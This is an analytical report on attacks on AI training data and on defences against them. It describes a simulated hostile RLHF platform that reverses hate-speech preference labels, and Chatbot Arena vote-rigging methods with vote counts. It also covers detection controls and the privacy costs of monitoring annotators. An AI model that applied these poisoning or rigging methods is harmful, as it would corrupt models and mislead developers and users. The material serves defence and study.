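Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, simulated what a hostile company could do with data passing through its systems, which neither case shows. Their hostile platform was software that takes a customer's preference comparisons and trains a reward model and then a language model. Before training starts, the software checks whether the comparisons concern a subject the attacker cares about. If so, it reverses some of the labels on that subject. Otherwise it works normally, so most customers would have no reason to suspect it.

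In the experiment, the customer wanted a model that produced less hate speech. The researchers took 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset and used a small classifier to find those that contained hate speech, about a quarter. They then reversed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the labels in that subset.

Reversing 25% of the hate speech labels, or about 390, lowered one reward model's accuracy by only one percentage point and another's by two. When the researchers reversed all of them, one model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1%. Hate speech may have accounted for most of that loss. If hate speech was as common in the test data as in the training data, and accounted for all the lost accuracy, the model's accuracy on that subject fell by about 27 points. A customer who looked only at the overall figure would see a slightly worse model and might blame the data.

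The researchers used these reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The largest had 762 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial chatbot. Reversing 25% of the targeted labels was enough to change the models' answers noticeably, as measured by the scores an uncorrupted reward model gave them. This is weaker evidence than a count of hateful answers would be, because the uncorrupted reward model was right only about two-thirds of the time and no people judged the answers. The effect also did not follow the same pattern in every model.

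A customer of this software would still have the original comparisons, and could train a second reward model on them with different software to see whether the two models disagree. An annotation vendor could carry out the same attack before delivering the data, and the developer would then have no original comparisons to check against.

### Which controls stop which attacks

To detect changes made after submission, a developer can keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The log uses a *hash function*, *H*, which turns any record into a short fingerprint. Nobody can in practice find a second record with the same fingerprint. If *e<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*th submission, its entry in the log is

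$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i).$$

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing one label changes every later fingerprint. The developer has to receive the fingerprints as the work arrives, because a vendor with the only copy could change a label and recalculate the fingerprints. The log can also cover instructions, task assignments and review decisions, so that a secret edit to any of these would be detectable.

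A digital signature adds evidence of who made a record, but it does not protect against tampering before the record is signed. After the March attack on LiteLLM, Dholakia and Jaff planned to sign releases so that users could confirm where they came from and detect later changes. LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version. The signature was genuine because the attackers had corrupted the process before the signing step. Similarly, a vendor that signs its delivery file at the end will sign whatever an insider has put in it. It is safer to sign each answer as the annotator submits it, ideally on the developer's platform, because a dishonest vendor's web page could display one answer and sign another. Neither a log nor a signature helps against an annotator who submits a false answer.

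To test a vendor without relying on the vendor's records, a developer can have a few of its own people work as ordinary annotators and keep copies of what they submit. If an answer comes back changed and no reviewer had reason to correct it, somebody has tampered with it. If someone alters 5% of a delivery at random, comparing 100 copies with the delivered answers has a 99% chance of revealing at least one alteration. If the attacker alters only 0.5%, the chance falls to 39%, and the developer needs about 600 copies to raise it to 95%.

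Seeded items with known answers can expose rewritten instructions too, but honest mistakes make the results harder to interpret. If honest annotators get 98% of obvious questions right, they will miss about 4 out of 200. Reversing 5% of all labels raises the number of misses to about 14, while reversing 0.5% raises it only to 5, which would look like chance. The developer should write these items itself and not tell anyone at the vendor which ones they are, because an insider can look up the vendor's own test questions and avoid tampering with them.

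Re-labelling a sample in-house works best when the developer divides the sample by subject. The weakest attack in Entezami and Naseh's experiment reversed a quarter of the labels on hate speech. If the developer's staff normally agree with honest annotators 73% of the time, they would agree with only about 62% of the labels on the hate-speech comparisons. In a sample of 60 of those comparisons, that drop would be twice the typical chance variation. A sample drawn from the whole dataset would need about 950 comparisons for the drop to stand out as clearly, because the attack reversed only 6% of all labels. The staff need to follow the developer's original instructions, or they will repeat any error that an attacker introduced into the instructions.

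Splitting work among vendors limits how much of the data any one of them can corrupt. If four vendors each supply a quarter of the data, an attacker inside one of them has to corrupt 20% of that vendor's work to poison 5% of the total. The developer can also compare the vendors' labels, and can drop a vendor without halting training. According to Fortune, Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, which must have made it easier for OpenAI to stop using Scale.

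But using more vendors gives an attacker more places to break in. If each vendor independently has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance that at least one of four is breached is 19%. An attack that needs a fixed number of items, such as 100 poisoned demonstrations, can succeed through any one vendor. Different vendors may also depend on the same software. The Next Web cites an estimate that LiteLLM was present in 36% of cloud environments, so one malicious release of it could reach several vendors on the same day.

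Secrets are harder to protect when rivals share a vendor. Mercor works for several competing American laboratories, and The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to add Chinese developers as clients. A developer can reduce this risk by giving each vendor only the files it needs and access keys that open nothing else. David also advises companies to practise cutting a vendor off quickly.

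A contract can limit subcontracting by requiring the vendor to name every company that handles the data, forbidding those companies to pass the work on, and giving the developer a right to inspect them. These terms should restrain an honest vendor that would otherwise send overflow work to a contractor it had not checked. They will not stop people who hide the arrangement, such as the North Korean teams that pass entire jobs to freelancers, but they may let the developer refuse payment or sue if the arrangement is discovered.

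Certification has a similar weakness, because an auditor depends partly on what the vendor discloses. An audit can still catch ordinary negligence, such as confidential files that anyone with a link can edit. Developers also need to check what a certificate covers. SOC 2, a common audit standard for American service companies, always covers security, but the company chooses whether to include "processing integrity", which means that a system processes data completely and accurately.

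## What fake reviews and coordinated Wikipedia editing show

Vendors seldom publish what they find when they investigate an annotator, so outsiders know little about how groups corrupt training data or how they get caught. Review sites, online shops and Wikipedia have fought small groups of dishonest contributors for far longer, and much of the evidence is public.

### The market for fake reviews

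*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) examines restaurant reviews on Yelp, whose software filters out about 16% of them as suspicious. Treating the filtered reviews as fakes, it finds that restaurants were more likely to fake reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which gain less from Yelp, were less likely to do so. Restaurants received more fake negative reviews when competition increased. Yelp's filter can misjudge reviews, but the businesses that Yelp caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting followed the same pattern.

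Restaurants with few reviews have the most to gain from fake ones, because a five-star review raises a restaurant's average from 3 to 3.4 if it has four other reviews, but barely changes the average if there are 400. A false label likewise has more influence on a subject that few honest annotators have covered.

Some Amazon sellers recruit real customers to write fake reviews. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups, where they recorded about 1,500 products whose sellers were buying reviews. The researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members each. A recruit buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the recruit has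 paid for the product, Amazon marks the review as a verified purchase.

After a seller started recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average rating rose too, but fell back within two to four weeks. To find out whether the reviews caused extra sales, the researchers used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions got little benefit from them, so the researchers used these products as a comparison group. The other products sold significantly better. Amazon eventually deleted roughly half the reviews of the products in the study, but took more than 100 days on average, by which time most sellers had already profited.

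### Finding accounts that act together

A careful paid review can read like an honest one, so researchers began looking for groups of reviewers instead. Mukherjee, Liu and Glance (2012), in *Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews*, first searched for sets of people who had reviewed several of the same products. They then ranked these sets by signs of coordination, such as similar wording, reviews posted close together, and ratings that were all higher or all lower than other reviewers'.

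Timing is especially useful for detecting coordinated accounts. CopyCatch, an algorithm that Facebook and Carnegie Mellon researchers published in 2013, looks for groups of accounts that "like" the same pages at around the same times. Dozens of strangers are unlikely to like the same ten pages within hours of one another. *Graph Learning for Fake Review Detection*, a survey, calls the equivalent pattern among reviewers "co-bursting". These checks work best while a campaign is running, because later activity can hide the burst, as *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals* points out.

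FRAUDAR, which Carnegie Mellon researchers published in 2016, doesn't need timing. It treats accounts and products as points and draws a line between them for each review. In its simplest form, it looks for the set *S* of accounts and products with the highest density:

$$\text{density}(S) = \frac{\text{reviews by accounts in } S \text{ of products in } S}{\text{accounts in } S + \text{products in } S}.$$

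Suppose accounts 1 to 4 belong to paid reviewers, who have all reviewed products P, Q and R. Account 1 has also reviewed S, and account 2 has also reviewed T, as camouflage. Three honest customers have reviewed two products each: account 5 reviewed S and T, account 6 reviewed S and U, and account 7 reviewed P and U. In total, the seven accounts have written 20 reviews of six products.

The algorithm repeatedly removes whichever account or product has the fewest remaining reviews. In this example, it breaks ties by removing accounts before products, in numerical or alphabetical order.

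| Removed | Reviews left | Accounts and products left | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 13 | 1.54 |
| Account 5 | 18 | 12 | 1.50 |
| Product T | 17 | 11 | 1.55 |
| Account 6 | 15 | 10 | 1.50 |
| Product S | 14 | 9 | 1.56 |
| Product U | 13 | 8 | 1.63 |
| Account 7 | 12 | 7 | 1.71 |
| Account 1 | 9 | 6 | 1.50 |

Density keeps falling after that, so the algorithm returns the densest set it found, which contains accounts 1 to 4 and products P, Q and R. The camouflage did not help, because reviewing S and T did not remove the paid accounts' links to the products they were promoting. This method does not always find the densest possible set, but the set it returns is always at least half as dense.

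If the four paid accounts also reviewed a bestseller with 1,000 reviews, adding it to the suspected group would raise the density from 1.71 to 2, and the algorithm would flag an innocent seller. To prevent this, FRAUDAR gives each review a weight of 1/log(*d* + 5), where *d* is the product's total number of reviews. Adding the bestseller then lowers the density from 0.77 to 0.74, so the algorithm leaves it out. On a Twitter network with 1.47 billion links, FRAUDAR found a dense group of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing that they used follower-selling services.

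Sellers who buy reviews leave this kind of pattern because they draw on the same small pool of reviewers. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2024) describes a network linking products that share reviewers, and a program trained to recognise the products with bought reviews. The program classified 82% of products correctly using only the network, compared with 77% using the reviews' text and 60% using images. The researchers argue that the network is also harder to disguise, since a seller would have to find reviewers outside the market for fake reviews.

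The program flagged 80% of the products with bought reviews, but also 16% of the others. If few annotators were colluding, a program that did no better at finding them would flag mostly honest people, as with the warning signs of rented accounts.

Outsiders can use these methods too, because reviews are public. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (2026) reports a method that identified 92% of a set of known recruited reviewers from public data alone. It also suggests that about one in eight verified five-star reviews on Amazon belongs to a coordinated campaign.

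### How the fraudsters adapted

Oak and Shafiq (2021, revised 2024), in *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services*, surveyed 36 agents who recruit reviewers and 38 reviewers. Agents tell reviewers to imitate ordinary customers by browsing before they buy, waiting before they post and not returning to the same seller too soon. Many reviewers also post some low ratings so that their history looks balanced. Eleven admitted giving bad reviews to products they had bought for themselves, even when the products were good, so their efforts to look genuine harmed other sellers.

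One reviewer bought a vacuum cleaner through an agent and received a list of other products to choose from. Amazon then recommended one of those products to the reviewer, based on similar customers' purchases. Its ordinary recommendation software had apparently detected the pattern in the group's purchases, which suggests that such groups are hard to hide.

The reviewers' annual incomes ranged from $25,000 to $230,000, and most knew that they were breaking Amazon's rules. A good income evidently does not stop everyone from breaking the rules for a free household appliance, at least when they risk losing only a shopping account.

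In July 2022, Amazon sued the administrators of more than 10,000 Facebook groups, and Facebook closed groups that Amazon had reported. In a follow-up survey of 32 agents, 26 had backup channels on other services. Some shared lists of trusted reviewers and admitted people to their private groups only after several completed orders. Oak and Shafiq nevertheless conclude that closing groups and suing their organisers work better than deleting reviews. During the six weeks they tracked Amazon's deletions, nearly half the products in their sample lost no reviews. The evidence for lawsuits is weaker, because it comes mainly from agents who were still in business.

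### Three cases from Wikipedia

In 2015, volunteer editors discovered that a paid-editing ring was running 381 accounts on the English Wikipedia. Its members looked for businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected, then charged them to publish an article and protect it afterwards. Editors called the ring Orangemoody, after the first account they uncovered. They found the other accounts by comparing edits and technical records, and announced on 31 August that they had blocked all 381.

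The ring's hundreds of accounts gave it reach, but one suspicious account could expose the rest. The investigation took weeks, but nobody knows how long the ring had operated. The edits that investigators could trace began in late April, about as far back as Wikipedia's technical records went, and their style suggested that the ring was older. A vendor that deletes its login records after three months would face the same limit if somebody questioned a year-old dataset.

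On the Croatian Wikipedia, the people responsible for stopping abuse were taking part in it. Each language edition has administrators, volunteers who can delete pages and block other editors. A group of nationalist administrators and editors controlled the Croatian edition from at least 2011 to 2020, played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist wartime government and drove out critics. A small group could control the edition because it had few active editors. In 2014, fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month.

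People could detect the bias in Croatian Wikipedia without an algorithm. Croatian newspapers reported it in 2013, and the education minister advised students not to rely on the site. Yet the group responsible kept control for about seven more years, because complaints went to the same administrators they were about, and Wikipedia's other editions were reluctant to intervene. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published an outside expert's report on the takeover in 2021.

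The longest deception, from 2012 to 2022, was mainly the work of one editor, Zhemao, who wrote more than 200 connected articles for the Chinese Wikipedia about invented or embellished events in medieval Russia. Zhemao used machine translation to read Russian sources and made up details to fill the gaps. Other editors trusted Zhemao, who posed as a scholar of Russian history and used additional accounts to support the pretence.

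The novelist Yifan uncovered the hoax in 2022 after reading about a great silver mine at Kashin and looking for more information. Some of the cited sources did not exist, and others did not support the story. The articles had seemed credible partly because they agreed with one another, but one person had written them all. Reviewers of training data often cannot identify an expert's errors, and they can make the same mistake if they treat consistency as evidence of accuracy.

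### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public website, is closer to preference labelling. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking, which developers cite in their publicity.

Hiding the models' names from voters does little to prevent manipulation. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that a simple program can recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy, mainly from its choice of words. In a simulated attack using about 1.7 million real votes, moving a model up or down one place usually took fewer than 1,000 false votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127, while raising the lowest-ranked model four places took only 381, because it had far fewer honest votes.

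The attacker also has to wait for the chosen model to appear. In the simulation, casting those 3,127 votes required about 206,000 prompts. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to avoid most of this waiting. Because the scores all depend on one another, a false vote against a rival just ahead of the chosen model helps that model even when the rival is facing a third model. An attacker can therefore use almost every vote.

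The researchers simulated 20,000 rigged votes with the models' names visible. Voting only in the chosen model's own contests raised it about four places on average, while voting strategically in every contest raised it about ten. The second method raised the model five or six places even when it never appeared in a contest. In a more realistic test with 25 models and hidden names, two versions of the second method raised the chosen model an average of about five and three places.

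Min and colleagues tested three defences:

- Suspending people who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack, but an attacker could avoid this by varying the votes.
- Comparing each person's votes with the usual pattern caught some attacks. When the attacker made about a fifth of the votes honestly, however, detection fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
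- Discarding unlikely results, such as a loss by a model with a 70% chance of winning, still let the chosen model rise six or seven places. This filter would also discard many honest votes, since such a model should lose up to 30% of the time.

Making each attempt more expensive looks more promising. Without any defences, the attack in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* would cost about $440, mostly to build the program that recognises the model. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare for each new one at a cost of about $2.20, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. Ignoring repeated prompts would not stop a developer that had hidden a recognisable signature in its own model's answers. Logins and limits on each account would also raise the cost. The paper also suggests publishing slightly inaccurate scores. An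 attacker who copied the public ranking to look normal would then stand out, but the scores would mislead honest readers too.

Both studies are simulations, and Chatbot Arena told the first study's researchers that it knew of no real attempt to manipulate its rankings. Still, annotators who compare unnamed models could use the same method to favour one developer's model.

### What carries over to annotators

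Vendors have their annotators' names, payment details and work histories, which is more than Chatbot Arena knows about its visitors, so creating hundreds of fake accounts should be harder. But Amazon's paid reviewers were real people with real payment details and purchases, so their recruiters did not need false identities, and someone who bribed annotators would not need them either.

However, the rate of fraud on Amazon is a poor guide to the rate among annotators. A seller who buys reviews can see them appear within days and profit from the extra sales, but a saboteur may never learn whether the developer used the corrupted work, let alone whether it changed the model. This uncertainty makes sabotage less attractive and makes it harder for attackers to learn from failure.

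Network methods would also need changes to work on annotators. Reviewers choose which products to review, so an unusual overlap between two of them is informative. If a vendor assigns tasks at random, an overlap between two annotators reflects only how the tasks were assigned. Where annotators choose their own tasks, FRAUDAR could search for groups that keep choosing the same ones. Where the vendor assigns them, it could instead link accounts that share rare phrases, unusual errors or payment details, as it would when looking for false identities. None of these methods would find a lone annotator who wrote 100 poisoned demonstrations.

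Zhemao's hoax lasted ten years even though anyone could read it. Private training data has no outside readers who might come across a false claim. A developer therefore has to pay someone to do what the novelist Yifan did, which was to pick a surprising claim and look for evidence outside the author's own work. Someone checking a specialist's demonstrations should look up a sample of the cited sources, not just confirm that the citations look right and the documents agree with one another.

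The Croatian case applies almost directly to annotation, because a vendor's reviewers also judge work and can get people removed. If the reviewers are corrupt, an honest annotator who complains to them may lose their job. The developer can give annotators a way to report problems directly to its own staff, and can have outsiders re-examine dismissals as well as rejected work.

The largest difference is that fraudulent annotation is harder to undo once somebody finds it. Amazon can delete a review and recalculate the rating, and Wikipedia can remove an article in seconds. Deleting an annotator's work from a dataset does not change a model that has already trained on it. The developer must retrain the model or try to correct it with further training, which is difficult if nobody knows what the model learned from the false data.

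Slow detection therefore does a developer more harm. If a vendor took 100 days to catch a colluding group, the average time Amazon takes to delete a review, and the developer began training after 30, the model would already have learned from the group's work. The developer could hold back work from new accounts until it had enough to compare, and meanwhile train on data from annotators with longer records. This would give checks more time to work, but it would not stop an attacker as patient as Zhemao, whose edits were trusted for years.

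## Monitoring annotators and what it costs them

Vendors monitor annotators as well as checking their data. According to Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company may collect an annotator's government ID, selfies, facial measurements, location and device identifiers. It repeats the identity checks at regular intervals and keeps the results for up to two years after the annotator last uses the service. Popular AI, citing a notice dated August 2026, reports that Scale also takes screenshots about once a minute, and sometimes records video, on some projects on Outlier, its platform for annotators.

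| What a vendor can record | Threat it addresses | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | False names, and one person opening many accounts | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Repeated face scans | Rented, sold or stolen accounts | Who works between scans |
| Location and internet address | Accounts that people run from another country, or several that run from one place | Whether the annotator is travelling or shares a home with another |
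| Screenshots and screen video | Pasted chatbot output, copying of a client's secrets, paid time with no work | What happens on a second device |
| Keystrokes and mouse movements | Pasted text and automated clicking | Whether the annotator is copying from a phone |
| Time on each task | Rushing and inflated hours | Whether a fast annotator is careless or skilled |

None of these records shows why an annotator preferred one answer. A video of someone reading two answers for four minutes and then choosing the one most colleagues reject could show a saboteur, a sincere dissenter or a person who misread the instructions. Monitoring is much better at detecting fraud than sabotage, because a saboteur who works honestly in every other respect does nothing unusual that monitoring could record.

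Screen records could clear an annotator wrongly suspected of sabotage. If a screenshot shows that the annotator chose answer A and the delivery file lists answer B, somebody changed the label later. But Scale deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and may keep video for 90 days. The evidence may be gone by the time a developer notices a problem in a trained model. Keeping every screenshot for longer would solve this, but it would considerably reduce annotators' privacy.

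### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Each was filed on behalf of one annotator (Rijo, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, 2026). noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000. Two complaints went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the French, Italian and Dutch regulators. According to the complaints, no single regulator takes the lead because Scale has no main office in the EU.

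The first allegation concerns trackers, pieces of code that report a visitor's activity to another company. The Dutch complaint includes a record of one annotator's network traffic on 22 May 2026. It showed connections to trackers associated with companies including LinkedIn, Google and the analytics firm Fullstory, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris group that studies platform work, found that such records could be rebuilt into a video of a whole session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which cites a Reuters report.

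The second allegation is that Outlier makes annotators submit ID documents and videos of their faces to the verification company Persona, then repeats the checks without explanation. The third is that four annotators asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and received no answer. Dated messages should make this claim the easiest to verify. Access to this data also matters to anyone a vendor suspects of cheating, because it is hard to contest a suspicion without seeing the records behind it.

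Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" and said it discloses its practices and requires consent for them. It told Reuters it uses its tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It said annotators switch on the screen-recording tool themselves. Scale also denied selling annotators' personal data or using it to train customers' models.

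Scale's notice says that its screen-monitoring tool cannot capture keystrokes except as they appear on the screen, but the allegation about keystrokes concerns different software, Fullstory. The advertising trackers are a separate matter. Scale's 2025 policy acknowledges sharing personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing. This sharing has no obvious use against saboteurs, so a good case for security monitoring would not justify it.

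Consent is also more complicated than Scale's public reply suggests. According to its notice, Scale's legal basis for screen monitoring under the GDPR is "legitimate interests" rather than consent. A company that uses this basis must weigh its interests against the rights of the people it monitors. Annotators can refuse monitoring, but they lose access to paid sessions on projects that require the tool. Scale's 2025 policy gives the same basis for identity checks, but the GDPR also requires a specific exception, such as explicit consent, for using biometric data to identify someone. The regulators would have to decide whether that rule covers Scale's checks and, if so, whether Scale met its conditions.

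No regulator had found any wrongdoing by 3 November 2026, and noyb's announcement gave no date for a decision. A recent Spanish case suggests that the regulators may ask whether Outlier collects more data from annotators' own devices than their work requires. The Spanish authority fined a company for making its drivers use their own phones for work applications that collected more data than their driving required, according to Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026). Spain is not handling any of noyb's complaints, however.

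Researchers at Northeastern University tested nine workplace-monitoring products and found that all nine sent workers' names, email addresses or other identifying details to outside companies, including Facebook, Google and a mobile advertising business. The result makes noyb's account more plausible, but it is not evidence about what Outlier's software sent.

### The lawsuits against Mercor

Criminals can steal the data that a vendor collects to prevent fraud. After intruders copied Mercor's files in March 2026, annotators began suing the company. By late April there were at least seven class actions, Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. HR Dive found at least four in the federal court for Northern California, all from independent contractors.

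In lawsuits over Mercor's data breach, plaintiffs also allege that the company monitored contractors' computers, shared the data with clients and used recorded interviews to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. *Mercor Data Breach*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Hausfeld, describes a suit filed on 21 April. The suit claims that the stolen data included screenshots from personal devices, which Mercor had collected with a monitoring program called Insightful. It also claims that Mercor's scoring systems created profiles of annotators, who could not properly see, correct or challenge them.

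Mercor has confirmed the theft of personal data, and its June notice offered two years of free credit monitoring to anyone who enrolled by 1 October. Mercor did not address the claims about screenshots or scoring in the notice. When the press reported the suits in April, the plaintiffs had only recently filed them and no court had ruled on those claims.

If the plaintiffs are right about the screenshots, Mercor's monitoring made the breach worse. The intruders could not have stolen screenshots that Mercor had never collected or had already deleted. Annotators also cannot replace a stolen face scan as they could a password.

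### How many of the accused are honest

Suppose that 1% of 30,000 annotators are malicious. A detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest annotators. It catches 285 of the 300 saboteurs, but also flags 1,485 of the 29,700 honest people. The fraction of flagged annotators who are honest is

$$\frac{1{,}485}{1{,}485 + 285} \approx 84\%.$$

The detector is rarely wrong about any one person, but there are 99 honest annotators for each saboteur. The table shows how the result changes with the number of saboteurs and the false alarm rate.

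| Malicious annotators | Honest annotators wrongly flagged | Saboteurs caught | Honest people flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 285 | 1,485 | 84% |
| 1% | 1% | 285 | 297 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 29 | 1,499 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 29 | 300 | 91% |

Nobody knows what percentage of annotators is malicious, and 95% is probably too high an estimate of the detection rate. In one of Traganitis and Giannakis's tests, their method detected none of the adversaries when each corrupted only a small share of the items.

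Constant monitoring also gives a detector many more chances to make a mistake. Scale's notice says that automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld payment, in severe cases after a single screenshot. If 30,000 annotators each worked ten hours a week under such a tool, it would take 18 million screenshots a week. Even if only one screenshot in a million led to a wrongful suspension, there would be about 900 wrongful suspensions in a 50-week year.

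One of the Scale documents that Business Insider found open to the public in 2025 named nearly 1,000 people whom the company had "mistakenly banned". The list isn't enough to calculate Scale's error rate, because the total number of bans is unknown and the list would omit any mistakes that nobody discovered. Most bans were probably for suspected spam or account fraud rather than sabotage.

A mistaken ban can cost an annotator money already earned as well as future work. *Is Outlier AI a Scam*, a review by the privacy company DeleteMe, found that Outlier's terms let it suspend an account without notice and withhold or delay payment while it investigates. The review found no clear way to appeal a decision not to pay. At Mercor's average of about $133 a day, a week's pay is roughly $930. If all 1,485 honest people in the first example lost that much, they would lose about $1.4 million in total.

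Annotators at Remotasks, Scale's other platform, say they lost access and pay. AFP reported that Kenya's Data Labelers Association was considering legal action over accounts that Remotasks closed in March 2024, allegedly without paying what it owed. Scale replied that it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for every completed task. The dispute may be about the facts, or about whether work that Remotasks had not yet approved counted as complete.

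### The platforms' case and the annotators' case

Platforms have good reasons to monitor annotators. Spammers got paid on Scale's Bulba project, people sell and rent annotator accounts, and North Korean operatives have obtained remote jobs under false names. If a client discovers fraud, it may cancel the project, and honest annotators lose their work too. Developers also want to keep their instructions and unreleased models secret, and someone who photographs a project could sell the pictures to a competitor.

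Vendors that pay by the hour have another reason to monitor annotators, because they need to know whether anybody was working. A source told Eastern Eye that Scale's monitoring exists to ensure accurate payment rather than to watch workers continuously. Explaining exactly why each annotator was banned would also help cheats.

Platforms argue that the work is attractive. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* quotes Scale as saying that contributors "choose when and how much they work". A parent or a student may value that choice more than a permanent contract. Appen, another vendor, said that it introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers counselling.

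DiPLab's Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for two years, disputes this account of flexibility. "You don't work when you want," Le Bonniec told Reuters, because annotators must wait for tasks to become available. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an annotator may be free to decline a task but unable to get one. Le Bonniec also said that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked for 16 of those hours would have less than five minutes per task. The bonus would therefore encourage the haste and long hours that fraud detectors are meant to catch.

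Worker organisations object to the imbalance of power as well as to the monitoring. Coworker.org argues in *Little Tech Goes Global* (2025) that small technology companies are spreading workplace surveillance, often without workers' knowledge or consent. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency GIZ, says high youth unemployment and weak regulation create conditions that let companies outsource data work on a large scale. Annotators with few other options cannot easily refuse a face scan.

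Annotators who object may also lose their jobs. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites media reports that contractors improving Google's Gemini models were fired after raising concerns about pay and conditions. It also cites an investigation that found that one platform Google used made workers give up their right to collective legal action. Each worker would then have to dispute missing pay alone, and a lawyer might cost more than the amount owed.

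Poor training makes false accusations more likely. In a survey by CWA, the US communications workers' union, 87% of respondents said they were regularly given tasks without adequate training. An untrained annotator may make the same mistake repeatedly, and a detector could flag the pattern as deliberate. In the same survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs. That belief might be a motive for sabotage, but it is evidently common among people who keep doing the work.

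### Whether monitoring creates saboteurs

Research on insider attacks gives vendors some reason to worry about resentment. In 2005, the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University published a study of 49 cases in which insiders sabotaged an organisation's computer systems. A specific event, usually a dismissal or a dispute at work, triggered most of the attacks, and revenge was at least part of the motive in more than 80%. Most of the attackers had already left the organisation.

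That study began with known saboteurs, so it cannot show how many resentful people become saboteurs. Many people lose jobs unfairly, but very few attack their former employers. Most of the saboteurs in the study had technical jobs, and some still had working passwords. A banned annotator usually loses all access and would need another account or another vendor to take revenge.

Experiments come closer to testing cause and effect. In 1990 the psychologist Jerald Greenberg studied factories that had temporarily cut pay by 15%. Theft rose much more where managers gave a brief explanation than where they explained the cut fully and expressed regret. How an employer treats people can evidently affect their honesty even when the financial loss is the same. This supports giving suspended annotators a full explanation, although stealing from a factory is easier and more profitable than corrupting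 a model.

Evidence on whether surveillance reduces misconduct is mixed. Thiel and colleagues reported in 2022 that American workers who believed they were being monitored electronically were more likely to cheat on a task than those who did not. They argue that monitoring made people feel less responsible for their conduct, and that fair treatment reduced the effect. But when Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015) studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff, theft fell and sales rose. Monitoring may work better when it is used to detect a specific offence that leaves a clear record, such as theft from a till. An annotator's dishonest preference leaves no such record.

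Mass monitoring is most likely to backfire when saboteurs are rare, because a smaller share of the people it wrongly accuses would have to take revenge to cancel its benefit. In the base-rate example, the detector caught 285 saboteurs and accused 1,485 honest people. If 1% of those honest people returned through rented accounts to take revenge, they would add about 15 saboteurs, as many as the detector had missed. Replacing all the saboteurs it had caught would take 19%. If only 0.1% of annotators were malicious at the start, however, the detector would catch about 29 saboteurs and accuse about 1,500 honest people, so revenge by 2% of them would cancel the benefit.

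### Less intrusive measures

A developer can exclude suspicious data without punishing the person who produced it. In the first example, the detector flags 1,770 accounts, or 5.9% of the workforce. If everyone produces the same amount, excluding the flagged accounts' work removes 95% of the saboteurs' data and 5% of the honest annotators' data. If the vendor still pays for that work, honest annotators lose no pay when they are wrongly flagged.

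This also has drawbacks, because a saboteur would keep getting paid and the developer would lose data that might include honest minority opinions. Having trusted people relabel a sample of the flagged work would recover some of that data and show which accounts deserve investigation. The method also requires less personal information, because a developer can compare labels with trusted ones without seeing the annotator's face or screen. It would still need a reliable record of which account produced each label, and it would not reveal whether two accounts belonged to the same person.

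Vendors could reserve closer monitoring for cases where they already have evidence. Baker McKenzie describes a Spanish Supreme Court decision that allowed camera footage as evidence in a dismissal for theft, provided the cameras were visible, signs announced them, and their use was necessary and proportionate. By analogy, a vendor could record screens only on projects with valuable secrets, tell annotators exactly when it was recording, and delete the files once it had paid for the work.

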